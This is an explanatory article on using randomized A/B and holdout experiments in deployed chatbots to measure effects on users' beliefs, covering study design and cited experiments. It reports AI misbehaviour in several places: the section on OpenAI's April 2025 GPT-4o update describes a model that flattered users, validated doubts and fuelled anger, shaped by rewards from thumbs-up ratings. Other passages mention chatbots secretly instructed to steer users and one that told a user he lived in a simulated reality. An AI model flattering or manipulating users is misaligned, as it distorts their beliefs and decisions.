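# Randomized holdout and A/B experiments in deployed chatbots for measuring effects on users' beliefs

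## What a belief effect is and why measuring it takes random assignment

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a live product and compares the outcomes. In a holdout experiment, it withholds a change, a feature or the whole product from a random group of users, the holdout group, and compares them with everyone else. Web companies routinely run both kinds, mostly to learn what people click on and whether they come back, and chatbot providers do much the same. These experiments could also measure whether a chatbot changes what its users believe, which providers have rarely studied. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could change many minds even if its effect were too small to notice in any one conversation.

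Suppose a city is debating whether to charge drivers for entering the centre, and a provider is running two versions of its chatbot. When someone asks about the charge, version A starts with faster buses and cleaner air and gets to the cost for low-paid commuters in its third paragraph, while version B starts with that cost. Both answers contain the same facts, all of them true. Someone reading the transcripts would see users ask a follow-up question, say thanks and leave, but couldn't tell whether the order of the paragraphs had changed anyone's opinion.

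Emphasis varies in this way. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written news summaries, gives the example of a story about donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The reference summary reports the study that found this, while the AI-written summary describes the country as gripped by "a growing scandal".

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect readers' opinions. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four versions of the history of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968: Wikipedia's, a default summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, or a GPT-4o summary with a liberal or a conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. The researchers then scored readers' opinions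 on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average scores were 3.47 for Wikipedia, 3.57 for the default summary, 3.67 for the liberal one and 3.36 for the conservative one.

A summary written without any instruction to persuade therefore moved the average by 0.10 points. People who read the same text differed from one another by far more, typically by about 0.7 points. Researchers call this spread the standard deviation (SD) and divide effects by it to compare results on different scales. Here, 0.10 divided by roughly 0.7 gives 0.14 SD.

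### What each person would have believed

Each user in the road-charge example has what statisticians call two potential outcomes: what she would believe after using version A and what she would believe after using version B. The difference between them is the effect on her. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) applies this idea to political attitudes, following work by Jerzy Neyman (1923) and Donald Rubin (1974). Each user uses only one version, so her other potential outcome never happens, and nobody can observe the effect on any single person.

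An average effect is easier to estimate. Suppose we could see both potential outcomes for four users, measured as support for the charge on a scale from 0 to 100.

| User | Belief after A | Belief after B | Effect of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| Nurse | 55 | 51 | +4 |
| Shopkeeper | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Van driver | 25 | 27 | −2 |
| Average | 47.5 | 45.5 | +2 |

The provider wants to estimate the average effect, which is +2. It can observe each person's belief under only one version, so it randomly assigns two users to each version and subtracts one group's average from the other's. There are six ways to split four people like this. If the cyclist and the nurse get version A, the difference is 29. The other five splits give 16, 2, 2, −12 and −25. Most of these estimates are badly wrong because the groups are so small, but the average of all six is exactly 2.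 Random assignment produces errors that favour neither version on average. These errors shrink as the number of users grows, because large random groups come to resemble each other in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including traits that nobody recorded.

If the users choose for themselves instead, the cyclist and the nurse pick version A because they already like the charge. The difference is then 29 every time. Adding a million more people who choose the same way would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

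An experiment randomly assigns users to groups, called arms. A belief effect is the difference that the arm makes to users' later beliefs, and the experiment estimates its average. The simplest estimate, called the intention-to-treat effect, counts everyone in their assigned arm, whatever they went on to do. Most people with version A will never ask about the road charge. If one in ten asks, and asking moves those users by two points, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.2 points. Dropping the users who don't ask can make the two arms no longer comparable, because one version may lead more people, or different people, to ask.

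### Why cheaper evidence fails

Providers already hold billions of transcripts, and a classifier that flags manipulative language costs little to run. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the scores from such classifiers track changes in belief. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday matters, such as whether to start investing, with a GPT-4o assistant that in some conditions had hidden instructions to steer them. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers scored the conversations with four existing detection frameworks. Almost every score had a near-zero correlation with the size of the change in belief. The highest correlation, for an overall rating of persuasiveness, was 0.137.

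Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the second rating directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their typical error was still 20 to 22 points. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change every time, without reading the transcripts, would have been nearly as accurate. The models also had each person's earlier rating, which a provider reading its logs does not have.

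Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Using a different model and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, they found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Both studies included models instructed to steer people, whereas the road-charge case involves no manipulation for a classifier to detect.

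Asking users whether their beliefs changed is no better. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, and 29 percent answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock think these people are mostly reporting how much they support the candidate, since they have no other way to express it when answering the question. People also misremember their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were.

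To measure this distortion, Graham and Coppock compared self-reported change with the results of randomized experiments on the same information. The self-reports pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental results in 12 of 20 comparisons, and a later correction note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, did not change that count. In one of their studies, 87 percent of Democrats said that a disputed accusation made them less likely to vote for a candidate. The experimental estimate for Democrats was 0.02 scale points, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so a real drop is possible.

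People can also fail to notice that something has influenced their beliefs. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 participants wrote about a public issue while an AI tool offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved toward the tool's position, and most of them did not notice the slant or its influence. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warnings did not help.

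A provider could compare people who use its chatbot every day with people who seldom open it, and might find that the heavy users favour the road charge more. But they may also be younger and more likely to live near a bus route, or people already warming to the charge may go to the chatbot to talk it through. Statistical adjustment can account for age and address if the provider has recorded them, but it can hardly account for curiosity or for a change of mind that came before the user's first question. Following the same users over several months does not solve this either, because the campaign over the charge continues during those months and may also change their views. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists the lack of causal claims among the limitations of field studies of chatbot use.

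### Version against version, and AI against no AI

A provider can ask whether versions A and B affect beliefs differently, or whether using the chatbot at all affects beliefs compared with not using it. These questions need different experiments, since only the second requires a group of people without the chatbot, and the answer to one may not help answer the other. If both versions raise support for the road charge by five points over what users would otherwise have thought, the A/B test will show no difference between them, and the provider could truthfully report that result.

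*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models from different companies and to one of twelve policy topics. Three quarters discussed the topic with the chatbot, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Policy views in the discussion group shifted relative to those in the travel group. The study found no significant overall difference between the six models. The models seemed to differ on one topic, US emissions targets, but across twelve tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in nine.

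Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these measures, so user ratings would have been a poor guide to influence. However, the null result is limited by the sample size, because only about forty people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect a small difference.

The travel group also used a chatbot, so the comparison isolates the effect of discussing a policy with an AI and does not measure the effect of having a chatbot at all. Other studies use different baselines. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants talked with one of four commercial models or, in one of the placebo conditions, watched a video unrelated to politics. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that were themselves slanted toward one option. Comparing the chatbot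 with the video captures everything people learn about the policy from the chatbot, while comparing it with the cards comes closer to measuring what conversation adds to a one-sided case. Neither baseline matches what real users would do if they lost access to a chatbot, which might be to open a rival one.

### Averages that hide opposite shifts

A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might make supporters of the road charge five points more supportive and opponents five points less. If the two groups are equal in size, the average belief effect is zero, even though the city is more divided.

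There are hints of this in the experiments. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the conversations. It had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls they used as a benchmark, where citizens discuss policies with one another and question experts. They suggest that chatbots flatter people's existing views more than other citizens do, but they did not test this, and the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) kept the facts constant and varied only whether the moral framing was pacifist or fiscally conservative. It reports backfire, in which people move away from the position that a message favours, though the experiment was small and exploratory. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda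 for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, write that people have very different ideas of what a chatbot is and whom it serves, so an aggregate result may hide different responses to the same answer.

Random assignment helps here too, because it balances the arms within each group of users as well as overall. A provider that knew which users supported the charge before assignment could estimate separate effects for supporters and opponents. It has to group users by what they believed before assignment, because the chatbot may change what they say afterwards.

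Results for smaller groups are harder to interpret, as Shu and colleagues found. The conservative summaries had a detectable effect only on conservative readers, while the liberal ones shifted liberals, moderates and conservatives by about 0.2 points each. The default summary shifted the sample as a whole but had no detectable effect in any of the three groups. The smaller group sizes could explain this, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group, which doesn't fit well with the overall result.

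### What changes inside a product

Nearly all of these findings come from people recruited for a single session. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used a typical design: each participant received one political issue at random, rated three statements about it, had the conversation or read the message, and immediately rated the same statements again. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, researchers told the chatbots to persuade, and the survey moved participants on after 500 seconds.

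Users of a deployed chatbot bring their own questions, sometimes to make decisions about a mortgage or a vaccination, and come back for months. They are also less likely to behave like people in a study. Mitchell and colleagues list such behavior among the weaknesses of controlled trials, along with short duration and dropout. They credit trials with causal evidence and field data with natural use at scale, and random assignment inside a live product could provide both.

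The effects could be smaller in deployed chatbots, since most conversations don't bear on any particular belief and an ordinary chatbot isn't trying to win an argument. They could also build up over time. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the study of historical summaries, says in the AlphaGalileo press release *AI’s hidden bias* that the study's modest effects "could compound" in people who often go to chatbots for facts. This is still a guess, because his participants read only two summaries in one sitting. Testing it would require keeping the same people in the same arm of an experiment for months.

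## What chatbot providers already test on users

Chatbot providers already assign users to different models at random, mostly to decide whether to release an update. OpenAI explains how it does this for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, days after the company withdrew an update that had passed its tests.

In the preceding year, OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Each combined many smaller changes to the model's training. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, which uses a set of reward signals to score the model's responses and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

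Once OpenAI's engineers have a candidate model, staff run offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced model designers also talk to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the automated tests miss. Safety evaluations mainly cover the harm a malicious user could do with the model, but they also cover its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad safety result can block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but at the time it used those results mostly to track progress.

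If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The company then compares the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, on which answer users prefer when shown two side by side, and on usage patterns. Users produce this data while using ChatGPT, so collecting it costs the company very little. But the company can learn almost nothing from it about what users believe. Someone who asks about the road charge can like version A's answer, prefer it to version B's and come back the next day, whether her support for the charge has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

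### The April 2025 update

The update that OpenAI withdrew had done well in its A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, picked a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested those on some users. A version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

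A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI also says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, during hands-on testing. However, three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

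OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive signals from users in the test. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

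OpenAI's early assessment attributed the problem to the combined effect of several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User approval therefore helped train the model and also helped judge it in the A/B test. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if it has become no more useful.

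OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the sycophancy in enough detail. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction would be a better signal for some purposes, but users can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that keeps telling them they are right.

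The April update probably affected some users' beliefs. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Someone who half suspects a colleague of plotting against her may well be surer of it after a conversation like that. But nobody measured whether users became more convinced of anything, so the size of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, which staff called GG, but this did not completely remove the sycophancy. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG as one of them. A test of HH against GG would therefore miss the sycophancy the two versions shared.

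OpenAI said it would block future launches over problems such as sycophancy and deception, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, test some models first on users who opt in, and improve its A/B experiments. It did not say which new signals those experiments would use.

### A warmer persona at Agnes AI

HH differed from earlier versions in many ways at once, so its A/B result cannot show how much of the extra use came from its manner. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of manner. They worked with Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform, to compare a warm persona with a neutral one. On 12 December 2025 the platform randomly divided 9,586 newly registered users between the two personas, and it kept each user on the same one for 18 days. Both groups used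 the same model with the same abilities, and only the system prompt differed.

The warm prompt instructed the chatbot to sound like a trusted friend or mentor, to acknowledge the user's feelings before answering, and to use "we". The neutral prompt instructed it to state the answer immediately and use as few words as possible.

Users with the warm persona exchanged 24.2 percent more chat rounds (a user's message and the reply). They also started 8.1 percent more sessions (separated by gaps of at least 30 minutes) and had the chatbot create 12.3 percent more files, such as images and slide decks.

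These percentages are relative to light use, since the average user had fewer than two sessions and about 11 chat rounds over the whole period. In a simpler analysis, the researchers estimated a gain of 2.3 rounds per user, and their standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.0. A few people chat far more than everyone else, so the standard deviation is about 41 rounds, and an effect that looks large as a percentage is only about 0.06 standard deviations.

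The effect also depended on why people came. Among those whose opening message asked for a concrete task, such as making a video, the persona had no detectable effect in the first session. People who came to chat and people who came for information each exchanged about 16 percent more rounds. The persona's effect on the number of sessions seemed to grow with time, from 3.4 percent in the first six days to 30.4 percent in the last six. The evidence for this growth is weak, as it is significant only at the 10 percent level, but if the growth is real, a one-week test would have missed most of the effect.

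The prompts also changed features that could influence what people believe. The neutral persona had to avoid hedging words such as "maybe" and convey "unshakeable confidence", while the warm one softened its claims with words such as "perhaps". If a user was upset, the warm persona had to put calming the situation ahead of being right. Some users asked about geopolitics and religion, and they may have trusted either the confident answers or the friendly ones more.

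The experiment cannot settle this, because it measured only use and output. Li and colleagues used the chat transcripts to classify what users wanted, but did not ask users for their opinions. They don't mention consent or an ethics review, so it is unclear whether users knew they were in an experiment.

### Choosing launches by who comes back

The Agnes result lends some support to the worry that A/B testing can favour traits no one intended to favour. If a provider keeps launching whichever version brings the most people back, it will favour any trait that has that effect. Some of these traits, such as answering more questions correctly, are good for users. Others, such as flattery, reluctance to admit ignorance or ending each answer with another suggestion, may keep people using the chatbot without helping them.

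Suppose a provider has five candidate models and launches the one with the highest return rate. Each model's return rate depends equally on how useful it is and how much it flatters users, and these two traits are independent and normally distributed across the candidates.

The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The return rate here is the sum of two independent parts, one from each trait, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of either part. The winner's expected lead is therefore 1.16 × √2 ≈ 1.64 standard deviations of a single part. Each trait contributes half of that lead, so the winner is on average about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate, though nobody measured flattery. If engineers build the next five candidates from the winner, the next round of testing can increase flattery further.

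Belief effects will increase in the same way only if their causes also bring people back. That is plausible for a chatbot that agrees with its users' opinions. But the order of the paragraphs in the road-charge answer probably doesn't affect whether anyone returns, so selection on return rates would leave its effect on beliefs to chance, and the provider would still not know about that effect.

Selecting updates by A/B test has little power to shape a model compared with training on a huge number of user ratings, because each launch decision is a single yes-or-no choice. OpenAI traced the sycophancy in the April case to training, so the case does not show that A/B testing alone can produce a sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic version did pass the A/B test and, if the employees' account is right, ranked above the other versions tested.

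Providers also reply that they do not choose by return rates alone. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It adds that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The HH test gives reason to doubt that last claim, since people were reportedly more likely to return to a version that OpenAI soon judged too flattering to keep.

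OpenAI's later decisions give mixed evidence on whether it put keeping users ahead of safety. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default, a model that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. The change risked driving users away, and some did complain that the new model was cold. In October, however, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

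The reply is reasonable for traits that a provider measures. A sycophancy evaluation that can stop a launch should limit how far selection increases sycophancy. Such evaluations give less protection against effects that none of them covers, and OpenAI's account of its launch process includes no check on whether a new model changes users' beliefs.

### Asking users about the chatbot

OpenAI has also studied its users outside the launch process. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined emotional use of the product, mostly in its voice mode. The researchers used a language model to classify more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them, and kept only the labels. The model first checked each conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. If it found one, it checked for more specific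 behavior, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

OpenAI also surveyed users through a short pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and received 4,076 responses in November 2024. Some came from a random sample of people who used the voice mode, and the rest from its heaviest users. The questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, such as whether they considered it a friend, and OpenAI linked the answers to its internal user identifiers. Those who called it a friend tended to have more conversations with emotional content. Even among heavy users, most rarely triggered the classifiers, and a small minority accounted for much of the emotional use.

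Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users over three months and found that emotional content increased for some and decreased for others. Because users were not randomly assigned to arms, the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused these changes. People also chose whether to answer the survey.

Later figures from OpenAI raise the same difficulty. After the release of GPT-5, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and they describe how it told an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. In these cases, the chatbot may have drastically affected someone's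 beliefs. But the 0.07 percent includes an unknown number of people who would have been ill anyway.

An ordinary launch test would probably miss such cases. If 100,000 people were using a new version, a rate of 0.07 percent would mean about 70 people, too few to visibly change the average rating or return rate. Some of them might even raise the return rate by coming back every day.

The pop-up survey still shows that a provider can question thousands of users and link their answers to their accounts. In an A/B test, the same pop-up could ask about a public issue instead of about ChatGPT. Companies don't have to publish their tests, and outsiders rarely see the data, so a provider may already have done this privately.

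Phang and colleagues did not add random assignment to their own study because they believe users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly when researchers are looking for harm. To study causal effects, they ran a separate trial with MIT, which 981 recruited volunteers completed.

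## Randomizing users between versions of a model

The trial with MIT is one of the few that kept people on one version of a chatbot for several weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three tasks (a set personal topic each day, a set non-personal topic each day, or any topic they liked), making nine groups.

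To measure belief effects, a provider could run a similar experiment on its ordinary users without assigning them tasks. It would have to make several design decisions before any user saw an answer from a new version.

### Choosing what differs

Comparing last month's model with this month's can show whether the update as a whole changes beliefs, which is enough for deciding whether to launch it. To find out why, the provider has to vary one thing at a time, such as the persona, the memory of past conversations or how readily the model agrees with the user.

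This is hard to do. Each voice mode in the MIT trial had its own system prompt, so the voice groups heard different words as well as a different tone. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Tailored to you*, when they tested personalisation at Google DeepMind. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

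After the first session, people in the memory group were already less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalisation, even though the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers suggest that the system prompt may explain the gap, because it included instructions on how to personalise.

The provider also has to decide how much the versions should differ. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user. They randomly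 assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks, with a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday.

People found the moderately warm version the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. An experiment comparing only the unmodified model with the warmest one would have missed the largest effect. The same could be true of agreement, since users may distrust a chatbot that agrees with everything they say about the road charge but not notice one that agrees slightly more often than it should.

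### Choosing the unit

The provider could randomly assign each message, conversation or account to a version of the model. Assigning by message works for measuring which of two answers a user prefers. It doesn't work well for measuring effects on beliefs, because each answer depends on earlier answers in the same conversation, so version B may continue an argument that version A began.

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned versions of OpenHands, an open-source AI agent that writes and edits software, to conversations rather than to users. A conversation kept its version if the user came back to it, but the same user could get a different version in their next conversation. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users, who could rate the agent from one to five stars after each piece of work. Ratings were about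 8 percent lower when the agent ran on GPT-5 than on Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven coding benchmarks.

Randomly assigning each conversation to a version of the model works well when users are rating individual answers. A programmer can rate one version's bug fix today and another's tomorrow, and the first rating need not affect the second much. This method is less suited to measuring beliefs, because they carry over from one conversation to the next.

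Suppose each user has 40 conversations in a month and the provider tosses a coin to choose the version for each conversation. At the end of the month, each user has one opinion of the road charge, after about 20 conversations with each version. The share of conversations with version A varies little between users, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√40, or about 0.08. If the provider instead tosses the coin once per account, each user's share is either 0 or 1, and the standard deviation is 0.5.

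The precision of the estimated effect depends on the number of users multiplied by the variance of this share. The variance is 0.25 when the provider assigns accounts and 0.25/40 when it assigns conversations, so assigning conversations requires 40 times as many users for the same precision. This calculation assumes that each conversation adds the same small amount to the user's belief, regardless of earlier conversations. If the chatbot has a memory feature, version B may also use notes saved while the user was talking to version A.

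The account is usually the better unit to randomize when measuring beliefs that accumulate over time. But an account doesn't always correspond to one person, since someone may have separate accounts for work and home, or share one with a partner. Assigning whole households or regions can limit spillover between users, but it leaves far fewer units to compare.

### Assigning accounts and logging exposure

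Before the experiment starts, the provider decides which accounts are eligible. It might include adults in the city who used the chatbot in the previous four weeks, and add new accounts when they register. Eligibility should depend only on what happened before a user could see either version. If the provider included only people still active in week three, a version that drove its critics away would look more persuasive than it was.

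The provider can then assign accounts with a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It adds a name for the experiment to the account identifier, hashes the result and takes the last four digits. Accounts with digits from 0000 to 0499 get version A, those from 0500 to 0999 get version B, and the other 90 percent stay outside the experiment. As long as a user logs in, she gets the same version on every device throughout the experiment.

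The provider should hash the account identifier together with a name that is different for every experiment. Otherwise, the same people would land in the first arm every time, and the effects of an old experiment could be mistaken for effects of the new one.

Counting the accounts in each arm can reveal faults in the assignment. If the provider splits a million accounts evenly at random, the number in each arm will typically differ from 500,000 by about 500. A count of 503,000 in one arm would almost certainly mean that something had gone wrong. For example, version B might crash on older phones before the app records that the user opened it.

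Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a fault like this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which reports an experiment that randomly paired people with an AI or a human stranger. To even out the groups, they had stopped assigning people to the AI in one batch. When they resumed, they forgot to reset the counters in their survey software, which then assigned all 50 people in the next batch to the AI. They corrected this by randomly excluding 34 of those people and recruiting 34 more for the human group.

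In the same experiment, people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead, so their original assignment alone would not show whom they had talked to. A provider has the same problem if it sends users to a smaller model when its servers are busy. It needs to log each user's assigned arm and the model, system prompt and memory setting behind every answer. The main analysis still compares users by assigned arm, but researchers can use the log to check how much the arms differed in practice.

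### Keeping the versions fixed

Both versions also have to stay the same until the experiment ends, but providers often change system prompts, safety filters and search tools before then. If a change affects one arm more than the other, the experiment compares one pair of versions before the change and a different pair after it.

A dispute over an experiment on Facebook shows how much this can matter. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta to study 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had consented to take part. For three months around the US presidential election of 2020, one group kept the ordinary feed, in which an algorithm decides which posts come first. The other saw the newest posts first. (Another experiment in the same project paid people to deactivate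 their accounts.)

People given the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms, and political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of what they saw. But the researchers found no significant effect on political polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

Facebook changed its ordinary feed during those months, including through emergency measures after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that misinformation's share of the news people viewed on Facebook fell by at least 24 percent. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the ordinary feed in the experiment therefore had unusually little misinformation, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally shows people less misinformation than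 a newest-first feed would. Guess and colleagues replied that their results might have differed without the changes, but stood by their findings.

The experiment fairly compared the two feeds as they were in late 2020, because both groups were using Facebook at the same time, but it is weaker evidence about the ordinary feed in a normal month. The criticism applies most directly to the results on misinformation. A bigger difference between the feeds might or might not have changed people's attitudes.

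Providers are likely to face the same difficulty with chatbots, since they might want to measure belief effects during an election, when they are also likely to change how the model talks about politics. They can't leave a dangerous fault in one arm to protect the experiment. If they have to fix something, they should fix it in both arms, record the date, and estimate the effect separately before and after the fix. This won't restore the original comparison if the fix works differently in the two versions, but it lets readers see when the comparison changed.

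### Novelty and carryover

People may react to a new version partly because it is new. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. A one-day test would have found an effect almost three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

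Other effects grew over the same period. People felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warmer versions, even as people found those versions less engaging. Agnes AI's experiment with a warm persona also gave some evidence of an effect on use that grew over 18 days. A provider therefore can't assume that an effect on beliefs will fade just because users find the chatbot less engaging. It needs to measure beliefs at several points, counting from the day each user first saw the assigned version.

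Novelty can work against a new version too. If OpenAI had run an experiment in the week GPT-5 replaced a more flattering model, it would have measured users' reaction to losing the old model's manner along with the effect of the new one.

Existing users also bring beliefs, saved memories and old conversations from earlier versions, which change what a randomized comparison measures without biasing it. If an earlier model had already persuaded most people who were open to the road charge, version A might change few existing users' minds, even though it would persuade newcomers. The provider can estimate the effect separately for new accounts, whose owners haven't used its older models. But many of them will have used a rival chatbot, and new users may not stay long enough to show a slow change.

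Swapping the two versions after a month, so that everyone uses both, can understate the difference between them if the first version's effect lasts past the swap. Suppose that a month with version A raises support for the road charge by two points compared with version B, and that half of this effect lasts through the following month. At the end of the second month, support will be two points higher among people who have just used A because of it, but still one point higher among those who used A first, so the comparison will show a difference of only one point.

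The provider can avoid this by randomly assigning accounts to four sequences: A then A, A then B, B then A, and B then B. The second and fourth groups both use B in the second month, so any systematic difference between their beliefs at the end comes from the first month. In this example, that difference would be one point. Comparing the first and fourth groups gives the effect of using A instead of B for two months, which would be three points if the effects add up. However, each group contains only a quarter of the users.

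### Looking only at users who raise the topic

Comparing only the users who discuss the road charge can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that neither version changes anyone's mind. In each arm, 100 cyclists ask about the charge without prompting, and their support averages 70 on a 100-point scale. Version B also ends its answers about parking with an offer to explain the charge, and 100 drivers, whose support averages 30, accept. Average support is then 70 among the people who discussed the charge with version A and 50 among those who discussed it with version B. Version B appears to lower support by 20 points only because it brought more drivers into the conversation. Comparing everyone in the two arms removes this false effect.

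The provider can still focus on people interested in the topic if it identifies them from their conversations before the experiment or from the first message they send after assignment, which they write before seeing an answer from either version. Li and colleagues used the first message to divide Agnes AI's users by what they had come for. Using the first message works only if the app looks the same in both arms. If one version shows people a suggested question about the road charge, their first message may depend on the version.

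Adjusting for how much people used the chatbot causes a similar problem. In the MIT trial, people with the text version averaged 4.35 minutes of use a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive one. Someone who uses the text version for six minutes a day is therefore a keener user, relative to her group, than someone who uses the expressive voice for six minutes. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use and reported that people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people with text. In the revised version, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

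Limiting an analysis to conversations with star ratings can also select users after exposure. In Chen and colleagues' study, users rated only about 5 percent of interactions, and those who left ratings tended to send more messages. In the rated conversations, users sent 32 percent fewer messages to the GPT-5 agent than to the Claude Sonnet 4 agent. If GPT-5 made conversations shorter in general, it may also have changed who stayed long enough to leave a rating.

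### What the longer trials have found

None of these trials measured whether a new model changed ordinary users' opinions on public issues. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. Heavier users scored worse on all four, but they had chosen how much to use ChatGPT.

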